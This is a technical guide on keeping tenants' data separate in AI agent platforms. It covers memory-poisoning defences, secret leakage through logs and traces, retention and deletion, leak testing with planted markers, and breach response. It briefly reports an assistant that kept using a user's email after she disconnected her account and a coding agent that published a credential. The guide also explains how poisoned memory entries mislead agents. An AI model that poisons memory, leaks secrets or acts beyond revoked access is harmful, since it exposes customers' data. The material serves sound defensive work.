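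A consistency check compares the retrieved records with each other instead. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent reasons from each record separately, then discards any record whose reasoning differs from the majority. The system also saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson about what to avoid. Against an attack like MINJA, it cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B.

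The paper's headline figure is a reduction of over 95%, but most tests did not show a reduction that large in the final outcome. On health records, an attack that wrote directly to the memory succeeded at the retrieval stage every time without the defence and at most about 2% of the time with it. Even with the defence, the whole task went wrong in 36% of cases in two of the four configurations, and in 13% and 6% in the others. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary health questions in three of the four configurations, by up to 12 percentage points.

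The method depends on having several comparable records, most of them honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker floods the memory with consistent false entries, which then become the majority. *MemForm* (2026) notes that the method is undefined for a single record. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), it also doesn't suit memories that store plain facts, because facts have no reasoning to compare.

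A consistency check can also fail when contamination is innocent. If Ben's agent retrieves three records from companies that accept small shortfalls and one from Birch, which doesn't, the majority is wrong for Ben and the check may discard the only record that suits him. A platform should therefore apply the `applies_to` filter first and run the consistency check only on the remaining records.

### Human review

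A human reviewer can recognise that a rule about shortfalls depends on a company's contracts. *AgentKernel* keeps memory private by default and lists human-approved export as one way to share it. Human review is a sensible precaution, but none of the experiments described here measured how many bad entries reviewers catch.

Reviewers who saw only the finished lesson would probably miss many harmful entries. Wei and colleagues cite a test in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries, often because each entry looked harmless on its own. A reviewer should see the original request, any code that will be reused, who will receive the entry, and the results of a few of those users' tasks with and without it. In the breathing-rate case, the cleaned question looked fine, but comparing 26 with −1 would have revealed the problem. Few platforms have the resources to review every run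 this way, so they should reserve it for entries about to reach more people.

### Removing an entry and everything made from it

Some bad entries will get through, and deleting the original may not undo the damage. Suppose Ben's agent uses Ana's 2% rule in run 5120, and the platform stores that run as another example. The rule is now also in a record that Ben created, with no visible link to Alder. Wei and colleagues found that undefended agents became easier to poison over successive rounds, as wrong results became examples for later rounds.

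The platform therefore has to record which entries each run read, as well as which run produced each entry. It can then follow the links:

```
withdraw(entry):
    if entry is already withdrawn: return
    mark entry as withdrawn
    for each run that read entry:
        for each new_entry made from that run:
            withdraw(new_entry)
    for each summary or skill made from entry:
        withdraw(summary or skill)
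```

Agents can't retrieve a withdrawn entry, but the platform keeps it until somebody has checked it. The procedure will withdraw many harmless entries, since a run may read four entries and use only one. If 20 runs read a bad entry, and 20 other runs read each of those 20 results, the platform could withdraw 420 entries. It can restore those whose results still hold when an agent repeats the work without the bad entry.

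*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a product, Zep Agent Skills, that already does part of this. It links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the product removes the dependent skills from search until they are repaired.

A platform without such links can only restore the whole memory to a copy from before the bad entry arrived, which also loses every good lesson learned since. Neither method corrects the reports Ben has already sent to his suppliers, but the links show that run 5120 read the rule, so the platform can tell Ben which reconciliation to check.

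## Limiting what is stored, who can read it and how long it lasts

The platform can find the reports that Ana's 2% rule affected only because it kept a record of each run. But any record it keeps may leak, so each platform has to decide how much of a run is worth keeping.

### Recording events without their content

Debugging and audits are the main arguments for keeping everything, and some laws also require logs. Khan and K S point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. These requirements will cover an agent that screens job applicants, for example, but probably not one that reconciles invoices.

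A log of events can leave out most of what the agent read. It can record that Ana's agent queried the ledger at 09:14 and that the query succeeded, without storing the 300 rows that came back. Khan and K S built a prototype that keeps only events. It reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts from 45 coding sessions to 15.2 MB and stored no prompts, messages or file contents. The researchers could still tell from these events that 40 of the agents' 3,548 requested edits had never succeeded. They also estimated that 23% of the episodes in which agents changed code ended without an independent check of the last change.

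The event log did not fully replace the transcripts. The researchers' rules once counted a command that copied a file to a server as a test of that file, and Khan noticed the mistake only by reading the raw sequence of tool calls. A sensible compromise is to keep events for as long as auditors need them, and content for the few weeks when someone might investigate a fault.

### How secrets get into the content

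Agents often collect secrets while looking for something else. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. (Environment variables are settings that programs share, and developers often keep keys in them.) *SlotGuard* (2026) gives an example from real session logs. An agent listed the programs running on a computer, and one line of the list contained a command like this:

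```
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<the real key>}" python experiment.py
```

The real key is a fallback that the computer uses if the variable is empty. A filter that looks for `api_key=` followed by a value would miss it, and the agent's next message to the model provider would include the key.

Saved permissions can also contain secrets. When a developer tells the coding agent Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approval in a local file, along with any key in the command. Some developers then publish that file with their code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of the code, shared settings and stored agent transcripts.

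An attacker could have immediately used 89.6% of the leaked credentials that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills. Deleting a credential from the original skill often did not help, because other developers had already copied the skill with the credential inside.

### Keeping secrets out or masking them

| Method | Where the real secret remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a secret store | Only in the secret store | The platform must know about the secret in advance |
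| Masking before storage | In the running agent and what it sends to the model | Filters miss unfamiliar formats |
| Masking on display | In the database, traces and backups | Anyone who reads the storage directly gets the secret |

A secret store is a separate service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. For Ana's bank account, it could work like this:

1. Ana connects the bank, and the platform puts the bank's access token in the secret store.
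2. Her agent calls `get_transactions(connection = "bank")`.
3. A program outside the agent's sandbox checks that Ana's run may use the connection, adds the token and sends the request only to the bank.
4. The program removes any copy of the token from the bank's reply, including from error messages, and passes the rest to the agent.

The run record then contains the word "bank" instead of a token. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tested one commercial product that works this way, in one configuration. Agent code called an outside service without ever holding the credential, and the product added no credential to requests to unrelated addresses. An injected instruction could still make the agent misuse the connection, for example by downloading more transactions than the task needs, so the platform also has to limit what each connection allows.

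This method doesn't work for personal data, because the agent has to read names and payments to match them. But the platform can reduce what it keeps afterwards. Instead of storing a ledger extract, it can store the query that produced it and let an investigator rerun it with their own permissions, though the ledger may have changed since.

Masking before storage catches secrets that arrive unexpectedly. Khan and K S's prototype first dropped every field that was not on an approved list, then substituted a label for anything that looked like a credential. The stored log contained none of the credential-like strings found in the transcripts. The second step alone would have been less reliable, because the filter and the final count both relied on known patterns and could have missed the same unfamiliar secret.

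A filter also has to cover every copy of the text. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, had a setting to hide a model's output, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) explains that it cleaned only the input and output fields. When a model streamed its answer, the software also recorded each piece as a separate event, so the whole answer still reached LangSmith. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) lists the first fixed versions as 0.5.19 for JavaScript and 0.7.31 for Python. A team can test for this kind of fault by giving an agent a made-up secret, running it with streaming on and off, and searching every store for the secret.

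Masking makes debugging harder, because a developer can't tell whether two calls used the same key. Giving each secret its own consistent label, such as `[token 1]`, solves most of this problem. *SlotGuard* instead gives the model a stand-in with the same format as the real secret, then swaps the real one back in when a command runs on the user's computer. This keeps the secret from the model provider as well as from the log.

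Masking on display is the weakest of the three methods but still useful when staff share their screens or look up a customer's run.

### What tracing software records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that tracing tools should not capture instructions, user messages, model outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the developer turns on their capture. By default, a trace therefore contains details such as the model's name, the number of tokens and any error.

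Developers who need the content can put it in the trace itself, which OpenTelemetry suggests for uses such as testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. A developer could then see that step 7 of Ana's run failed without permission to open the bank transactions.

The second option can store more content than a developer expects. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry's guidance is that tools should pass content to the upload function whether or not they keep the trace. A platform that keeps 1% of its traces could therefore store the content of every run.

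Some widely used products, such as Sentry, have the opposite default and include the inputs and outputs of models and tools. Before version 3.0, Sentry's Python software treated them as personal data and left them out, so a routine upgrade could start sending Alder's ledger to another company. OpenAI's kit for building agents also includes them by default, but developers can remove them and keep the record of steps.

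Turning off one kind of record may leave others in place. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer had disabled both tracing and the kit's local logging but still found sensitive data in the logs on OpenAI's website. The likely cause is that OpenAI's Responses API stores each response by default, and a separate setting, `store`, controls this.

### Readers outside the main access checks

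Ownership checks protect the pages and programs that customers use, but logs often sit in a different database with its own access rules. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could query and fully control without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and API keys in plain text. The researchers found it within minutes by checking DeepSeek's public web addresses for unusual open connections. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Even a perfect ownership check in the chat application would not have prevented this exposure, or the one from 302.ai's open file storage.

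Support staff can usually find a failed step from the event log alone. If they need to read a run's content, the platform can require a support ticket and Alder's approval, give access to only that run and end the access after an hour. Alder should also be able to see who has read its runs.

Permanent staff credentials are dangerous because they give access to every customer's data. In October 2026 an attacker used internal credentials from Zeabur, a hosting company, to read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. Zeabur also missed them when it replaced other credentials after a break-in that August.

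Tracing services are attractive targets because they hold many customers' records and sometimes their keys. LangSmith processes nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security. Miggo found that an attacker could take over a logged-in user's LangSmith account if the user opened a malicious link. It reported the flaw on 1 December 2025, and LangChain fixed its hosted service by 15 December. Customers who ran LangSmith themselves had to wait until 20 December for a fixed version. A platform that runs the software in-house keeps its traces away from the vendor but has to install such fixes itself.

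Two other tracing services have had break-ins. Secure Blink reports that Braintrust told all its customers to replace their API keys after someone got into its Amazon cloud account. At Comet, which makes the tracing platform Opik, an intruder used a key from an inactive account in October 2026. The account had no administrator rights and could not open customers' workspaces. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a flaw in Opik's settings for AI providers still let the intruder obtain 29 keys. Opik needs such keys because it uses models to grade other models' answers. A platform should give a tracing service a separate key with a low spending limit. The platform can then cancel that key without stopping its agents.

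Ordinary business software can hold personal data too. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers. The breach affected some people who had only sent OpenAI a help request.

Model providers receive everything the agent reads. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that some prompts they had sent in June and July 2026 had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had saved samples of customers' requests in a private repository to use in software testing. One of its coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples and tried secrets found in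 them. The customers could not have deleted these copies themselves, and many probably did not know the copies existed.

### Encryption with a key for each tenant

A platform can encrypt Alder's records with one key and Birch's with another, and keep the keys in a separate service. Someone who steals a disk, a backup or a copy of the database then can't read the records. If one tenant's key leaks, the other tenants' records stay protected.

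This does not stop Ben if the application decrypts records for anyone who asks. He requests Ana's run, and the server finds it without checking the owner. The server sees that the run belongs to Alder, fetches Alder's key, decrypts the run and sends it to him. Choosing the key from the caller's login works better:

```
# Faulty
run = find_by_id(run_id)
key = key_for(run.tenant)

# Safer
run = find_by_id(run_id)
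key = key_for(caller.tenant)
```

In the second version, the server tries to open Alder's record with Birch's key and fails. Ana's colleagues share her tenant's key and could still read her payroll run, so the platform needs the ownership check in either case. Background jobs that can use every tenant's key need particular care.

Two break-ins in autumn 2026 show the difference between stealing encrypted data and reaching a system that can decrypt it. Heaton reports that an intruder at TiDB Cloud, a database service, copied a table of customers' encrypted API keys. At Railway, a hosting company, an intruder may have accessed customers' encrypted settings and obtained some of them decrypted. Railway told every customer to replace all their credentials.

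Some model providers encrypt the hidden reasoning a model produces before answering and send it to the developer as a block to include in the next request. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers used weaker models to extract reasoning, API keys and passwords from such blocks. The flaw affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of the material came from public logs. A model can read a block only after the provider decrypts it, so the providers apparently decrypted blocks for people who had merely found them. Developers should therefore treat an encrypted block in a run record as sensitive and remove it before publishing a log.

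### How long providers keep the data

The periods for OpenAI and Anthropic in this table come from their standard 2025 terms. Providers change these terms, so a platform should check the current ones before promising its customers a deletion date.

| Data | Standard lifetime | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent data in Microsoft's Foundry | Until somebody deletes it | The customer's own deletion |
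| Stored responses in OpenAI's Responses API | 30 days | Setting `store` to false |
| API inputs and outputs at OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to 30 days | A zero data retention agreement; longer for some suspected misuse or legal duties |
| LangSmith traces | 14 days | 400 days if somebody adds feedback |

*The AI Observability Leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports the LangSmith retention periods and adds that customers of the hosted service could not change them. If Ana clicks "thumbs down" because her agent missed an invoice, LangSmith keeps Alder's bank transactions for 386 more days. A platform can avoid this by storing the feedback in its own database with only the run's identifier.

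Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider processes a request without keeping it. Such an agreement can rule out some features, such as tracing in OpenAI's agent kit, which is unavailable to these customers according to the kit's documentation page, *Tracing*. If they send their traces to another company instead, that company stores the data under its own terms.

Customers also cannot directly confirm that a provider has deleted anything. The Dragos study of decoy secrets in prompts is a rare outside test. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret went to one provider in one prompt, so any use of it showed where it had leaked. *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that attackers used secrets from three providers, including some from requests marked for zero data retention.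 OpenRouter then removed three providers from its service.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) concludes that zero data retention is "a promise, not a control". McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that find secrets before they reach a model, but the decoys support his conclusion. A zero-retention agreement is a poor reason to put a password in a prompt, but it is still worth having because a provider that honors it has less data to lose in a later break-in.

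### What remains when Ana deletes her conversation

Suppose Ana's agent reconciles the invoices on 1 June, and she deletes the conversation on 3 June. The platform removes the 26 records it shows in that conversation, but the other 30 items remain.

| Items | Number | Deleted with the conversation? | What the platform still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, tool arguments, tool results and answer | 26 | Yes | Nothing |
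| Trace copies | 26 | No | Ask the tracing service to delete them |
| Files | 3 | No | Delete them from object storage |
| Memory entry | 1 | No | Ask Ana whether to keep the rule, and withdraw it if not |

Unless someone asks the tracing service to delete its copies, it will keep them until 15 June, or until July of the following year if Ana left feedback. The files and the memory entry have no expiry date. There may also be copies outside the 56 items, such as a stored response at the model provider, a cached answer or the snapshot Ana shared with the auditor.

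To delete every copy of a run, the platform has to attach the run's identifier to each copy as it is created. A deletion job can then go through every store, retry any that do not respond, and tell Ana that it has finished only when all of them have confirmed. Until then, the platform can hide the run from everyone. An expiry date on each copy is a second safeguard in case the job misses one.

Under the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask an organisation to erase data about them, and it normally has a month to respond. It may refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. If it erases the data, it normally has to tell anyone it has passed the data to, which here would include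 the tracing service.

An erasure request may come from someone who has never used the platform. For example, a supplier's former employee could ask Alder to erase her name and phone number, which Ana's agent read in an email. Alder would have to answer the request, and the platform would have to help Alder find her details in tool results, traces and files. The search is much easier if the platform deleted most of that content weeks earlier.

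### Backups

Deleting a record from the live database does not remove it from backups. If the platform keeps each nightly backup for 35 days, the copy from 2 June will contain Ana's run until 7 July. Editing old backups is slow and can damage them, so platforms usually let them expire.

Restoring a backup can bring deleted data back. Suppose the database fails on 20 June and the platform restores the copy from 2 June. Ana's conversation will reappear unless the platform keeps a list of deleted runs outside the database and uses it to delete them again before customers can log in. The list should contain only run identifiers and dates, so that it does not become another copy of the data.

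Encrypting each run with its own key allows faster deletion. The platform can destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. With one key per tenant, the platform could not erase a single run this way, because destroying Alder's key would erase all of Alder's runs. The method also fails if the platform backs up the keys with the data, and it does not affect copies that left the platform in readable form, such as the traces.

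### When a court forbids deletion

A court can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI had been removing chats within 30 days of users deleting them, but the order required it to keep them, even though those users had no part in the case.

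The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, its Plus, Pro and Team plans, and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a higher judge upheld it in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order. The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

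An agent platform should therefore avoid promising that deletion is always final, and its terms should mention legal holds. It also needs a way to apply a hold without stopping deletion for everyone. If a court orders Alder's records kept, the platform can move them to a separate store that only a few named people can open, and keep deleting Birch's on schedule. When the hold ends, the deletion job should remove all records past their normal deletion date.

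## Testing the separation and responding when it fails

A platform with all the controls described so far can still leak if someone adds a new route or turns off a database rule during an upgrade. A reviewer can find many such mistakes in an afternoon with four test accounts. The reviewer needs the operator's written permission and should request only records belonging to the test accounts. If a request returns a real customer's data anyway, the reviewer should stop and report it rather than collect more as proof.

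### Two tenants and four users

1. Create two tenants with two ordinary users each, such as Ana and Amir at Alder, and Ben and Bea at Birch. None of them should be an administrator.
2. Run an agent as each user, on a task that calls tools, writes files and saves a memory entry.
3. List every identifier the runs produced. The database is a better source than the screen, which shows only some of them.
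4. List every path by which a record can leave the platform.
5. Request each record as each user through each path, and save the full replies.

Suppose each run leaves one record of each of 20 types, which makes 80 records, and the platform has the five read paths listed earlier: the run page, the API, the live stream, exports and evaluation tools.

| Who asks | Requests | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
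| The owner | 80 × 1 × 5 = 400 | The record |
| The owner's colleague | 80 × 1 × 5 = 400 | "Not found" |
| The two users of the other tenant | 80 × 2 × 5 = 800 | "Not found" |
| All four users, with a made-up identifier for each type | 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 | "Not found" |

At 10 requests a second, the 2,000 requests take a little over three minutes.

The first row is a control that should succeed. If Ana can't export her own tool result, Ben's failure to export it isn't evidence that their runs are separated, because the export may be broken or may never include tool results. The last row is a control that should fail, and Ben should get the same refusal when he asks for Ana's run.

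The reviewer has to search the replies for text from the owner's record, because status codes don't reliably show whether the record leaked. A server can return a success code with an empty page, or an error code with a message that contains text from the record.

Some leaks appear only with an unusual request. If an address contains two identifiers, Ben should combine one of his own with one of Ana's. The AutoGPT and PraisonAI flaws worked this way. He should also try requests without an identifier, try lists and searches, and request a record just after Ana has opened it, when it may be in a cache. To test the live stream, he has to subscribe before Ana's run starts.

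Tests of commands such as stop, restart and delete come last and use runs that nobody needs, because a successful deletion would spoil the other tests. Ana should also share a run with Amir, check that he can open it, then stop sharing it and check that he no longer can.

A program can repeat these tests before every release. It should read the list of routes from the server's code and fail if any route has no test. Without that check, the tests are most likely to miss newly added routes.

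### Markers for reused material

Those requests test what people can fetch, but an agent can also bring in another tenant's material without being asked. To check for this, the reviewer puts a unique, harmless piece of text, called a marker, in one tenant's run and searches for it elsewhere.

A random code of 12 characters, each chosen from 32, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible values, so a model will not produce it by chance. The reviewer should put a different code in each of the request, the tool results, the files and the memory entry. If one turns up in Ben's run, the reviewer can tell where the leak began.

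When a model summarises a run, it may drop a code but keep the lesson saved with it. The reviewer therefore also needs a second kind of marker, an odd rule that changes a result. For example, Ana's agent could save "Treat a payment up to 2.37% below the invoice as settled". Ben's test data would include two invoices for $1,000, one paid with $977 (2.3% short) and the other with $976 (2.4% short). An agent that tolerates small shortfalls without having seen the rule would probably treat both invoices alike. If Ben's agent settles only the first, it has almost certainly received Ana's rule.

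The test then takes five steps:

1. Plant the markers in Ana's run, and wait for any background jobs that summarise runs or update the memory.
2. Give Ana's agent a similar task. It should retrieve the markers. If it doesn't, the memory is not working and a clean result for Ben would mean nothing.
3. Give the other three users' agents similar tasks, some in Ana's exact words and some in different ones.
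4. Search their answers, tool arguments, files, memory and cached replies, and everything their models received as input.
5. Delete Ana's run and search every store again.

The inputs matter in step 4 because an agent can read a marker without mentioning it. The codes will also appear in the platform's central logs, which is acceptable if each copy carries Alder's label and Ben cannot open it. Any copy found in step 5 is one the deletion job missed.

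AWS recommends regularly reviewing what agents have stored and simulating memory poisoning. A reviewer can use the same markers for the simulation by planting the odd rule through ordinary queries, as an attacker would.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose Ben's agent carries out 300 tasks and no marker appears. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. For n clean trials, the bound p comes from:

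```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Leaks a day this allows, at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may well be zero, but 300 clean trials cannot distinguish zero from several thousand leaks a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the reviewer asks 30 questions 10 times each, and the repeats always give the same result, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%. An attacker will choose questions that a sample of ordinary tasks does not include.

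A route without an ownership check leaks every time, so one well-chosen request is enough to find the fault, and 299 repeats would add no information. Other faults depend on timing. The cancelled requests that mixed up ChatGPT users' data in 2023 would rarely have caused trouble on a quiet test system, so the reviewer should repeat the marker test under heavy load while a program cancels some of the requests halfway.

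The strongest guarantees come from the platform's structure, and a reviewer checks those by reading code and settings. They can confirm that no tool lets the model choose a tenant, for example, and that every cache key includes one. Some of this is quick. In PostgreSQL, the following query lists the tables in the main schema that lack full row-level security:

```
select relname from pg_class
where relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
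  and relkind in ('r', 'p')
  and not (relrowsecurity and relforcerowsecurity);
```

An empty result means that row-level security is on for every table checked and applies to the tables' owners too. Somebody still has to read the rules and check that the application doesn't log in as an administrator.

Inspecting the code cannot replace sampling either. In a paper on securing multi-agent systems, AWS describes source-code scanning tools as largely ineffective for a language model's reasoning. Reading the code can establish that Ben's agent has no route to Alder's ledger, but only trials can estimate how likely Carla's agent is to put Birch's figures in Alder's report during a session she has approved for both companies.

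### Logging reads

Many systems log changes but not reads. After a leak, the platform then knows that a faulty route existed but not who used it. An entry in a read log can be short:

```
time     = 12 June, 09:14:07
reader   = Ben, Birch
record   = run 4417
owner    = Ana, Alder
path     = export
result   = returned
```

When the server writes a log entry, it should copy the owner from the record it fetched, because the request may name the wrong one. The log should also cover agents' reads from memory and caches, and downloads from object storage, which the storage service has to log itself. Since the log contains no content, the platform can keep it for a year or more at little risk.

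Three alerts would catch much of the misuse described earlier. The thresholds here are examples, and an operator should set its own based on its customers' normal behaviour.

| Alert | Threshold | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The reader and the owner belong to different tenants | 1 read | Support staff using their separate function |
| One account reads many different runs | 200 an hour | A large export |
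| One account receives many "not found" replies | 50 an hour | An old script that asks for deleted runs |

The first is the most useful, because a correct platform never triggers it in ordinary use. An attacker who sends 10 requests a second would trigger the second within 20 seconds if the requests succeed, or the third within five seconds if they fail. An attacker who sends one request every two minutes would stay below both limits and still try 720 identifiers a day, so the platform also needs daily limits.

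AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* warns about platforms that record memory events but connect them to no alerts, and so discover poisoning only in the review after an incident. It describes five levels of maturity:

| Level | Separation of memory | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | None; agents, users and sessions share one memory | Contamination looks like normal operation |
| 2. Emerging | By user or session, with basic access rules | Central logs that people review, mostly after the event |
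| 3. Defined | The service fills in each user's and session's path automatically | Several checks before a write, including filters for personal data |
| 4. Proactive | As level 3, with a signature check on every read | Alarms on unusual access, and quarantine of false entries |
| 5. Optimized | Written rules that an auditor can check | Routine simulated attacks, and alerts that trigger containment |

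The marker test needs only four accounts, so it is worth running at level 2, as soon as the memory has boundaries, rather than waiting until level 5.

### A leak or an invented answer

Customers are often the first to notice a leak. Landymore describes in Futurism how a customer of the accounting company Sage reportedly asked the company's AI assistant for recent invoices and received other customers' data along with their own. That customer could presumably recognise which invoices were not theirs, but in other cases nobody can tell whether the data belongs to anyone.

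Paul (2026) reported such a case for Reuters in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. A Meta employee who used it for fishing forecasts also received a message giving a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared he was seeing someone else's accounts. Other employees received messages about orders they had not placed and childcare they had not requested.

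Meta said the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of these messages, but Reuters could not establish whether it had. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, Ma (2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team said built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions had led the agent to invent things, often about money or security. Ma also states that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed them.

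The explanation is plausible, but the messages alone cannot prove it, because a model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. A third possibility is that an agent is showing users their own data, obtained in a way they did not expect. For example, another employee's Muse reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. Reuters and outside testers reproduced that kind of access, which on Android came through the phone's notifications.

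Meta could search its records for the two balances. Suppose a million users had each connected two accounts, with balances spread evenly over the million possible amounts, in cents, between zero and $10,000. An invented balance would match about one user's first account by chance, but an invented pair would have only about a one in a million chance of matching both of any user's accounts. A match on both would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the model invented the balances, since balances change and a model can copy a figure wrongly.

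The record of the run can answer the question more directly, if it includes everything the model received:

| Explanation | What the run record would show |
|---|---|
| Another customer's data leaked | The balances are in the model's input, from someone else's account, memory or cache entry |
| The user's own data arrived unexpectedly | The balances are in the input, from the user's own phone or accounts |
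| The model invented them | The balances are nowhere in the input |

The last row has one exception. If the company had trained the model on customers' conversations, the model could repeat a real figure that was not in its input.

A list of sources and their owners will often be enough, and the platform can keep it after deleting the content. But in a fault like the one that mixed up replies at ChatGPT, the list would show the expected owner even though the data belonged to someone else. This is another reason to keep the full input for a few weeks.

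Sometimes a single date narrows the possible causes. In August 2026 Claire Vo, a user of the personal assistant Instinct, found that it was still using her email after she had disconnected her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database, the last email Instinct had stored predated the disconnection. This suggested that Instinct had kept copies of her email rather than continued to access her mailbox. Investigators could not draw a similar conclusion from the Muse messages because the bank balance in them had no source or date to check.

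### Containing a leak

The platform should first close the path, even before it understands the fault. Sage suspended its assistant. Meta suspended the sharing of Muse chats in October 2026 after researchers opened 6,800 shared conversations, some with internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Acting quickly is easier if each read path has its own switch, so that staff can turn off exports without stopping every customer's agents.

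Staff should next save the evidence by copying the logs, caches and affected memory entries to a restricted store and pausing any deletion job that would remove them. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, gives similar advice to companies whose data has reached a public AI app, but lists preserving evidence before containing the risk. A platform that is still leaking should close the path first, then save the evidence before purging anything.

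The read log then shows whose runs were exposed. If the fault was in exports, the query might be:

```
select owner, record, reader, time from reads
where path = 'export'
  and result = 'returned'
  and reader_tenant <> owner_tenant
  and time between fault_released and path_closed
```

Investigators should search the read log from the release that introduced the fault, which may be months before anyone reported it. They should also run a query for colleagues who read each other's runs without permission. If the platform has no read log, its operator has to assume that somebody saw every run the faulty path could reach. The operator may then have to notify every customer, even if only ten runs were exposed.

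Next, staff search the exposed runs for passwords, keys and tokens, including in tool results and the agent's own messages, and have the owners or issuers cancel any they find. The platform should cancel the credentials it controls, such as the token for a bank connection, without waiting for the customer.

The platform also has to purge copies on the recipient's side. If Ben's agent read Alder's ledger, extracts may be in his run record, its trace copies, his files and any lesson his agent saved. Deleting Ana's run doesn't remove these. The platform can use the links between runs and entries to withdraw what came from the leaked data, clear the affected caches and ask Ben to delete anything he downloaded.

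Before reopening the path, the reviewer repeats the two-tenant test, with the request that leaked added to it permanently.

### Who to notify, and by when

Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. For Ana's invoices, Alder is normally the controller and the platform a processor. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or access to it, that results from a security failure, whether or not the company calls it a breach. Lovable denied that it had suffered a data breach in April 2026, according to OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026).

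| Who must act | Whom they tell | Deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform, as processor | Alder | Without undue delay | None |
| Alder, as controller | The data protection authority | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible | The breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Alder, as controller | The people affected | Without undue delay | The risk to them is not high, or another legal exception applies |

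The law firm Bird & Bird points out that a processor has to report every breach, however minor, so the platform cannot decide for Alder that a leak is too small to mention. The platform has to notify the authority directly about breaches of data it controls itself, such as its customers' login details.

The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains that this is when it is sufficiently certain that personal data are affected. Suppose Ben reports strange supplier names at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the platform finds them in Alder's ledger and tells Alder at 15:00. Alder then has until 15:00 on Friday. If the names might be invented, the 72 hours may not have started, but a regulator is unlikely to be lenient with a platform that cannot tell because it kept no records.

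Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the notice to include the approximate number of people and records concerned, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact. The platform's read log is the obvious source for the numbers. Alder can supply the information in stages, but it must give reasons if it is late. It must also document every breach, even one it does not have to report. The UK's version, *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*, has the same 72-hour limit.

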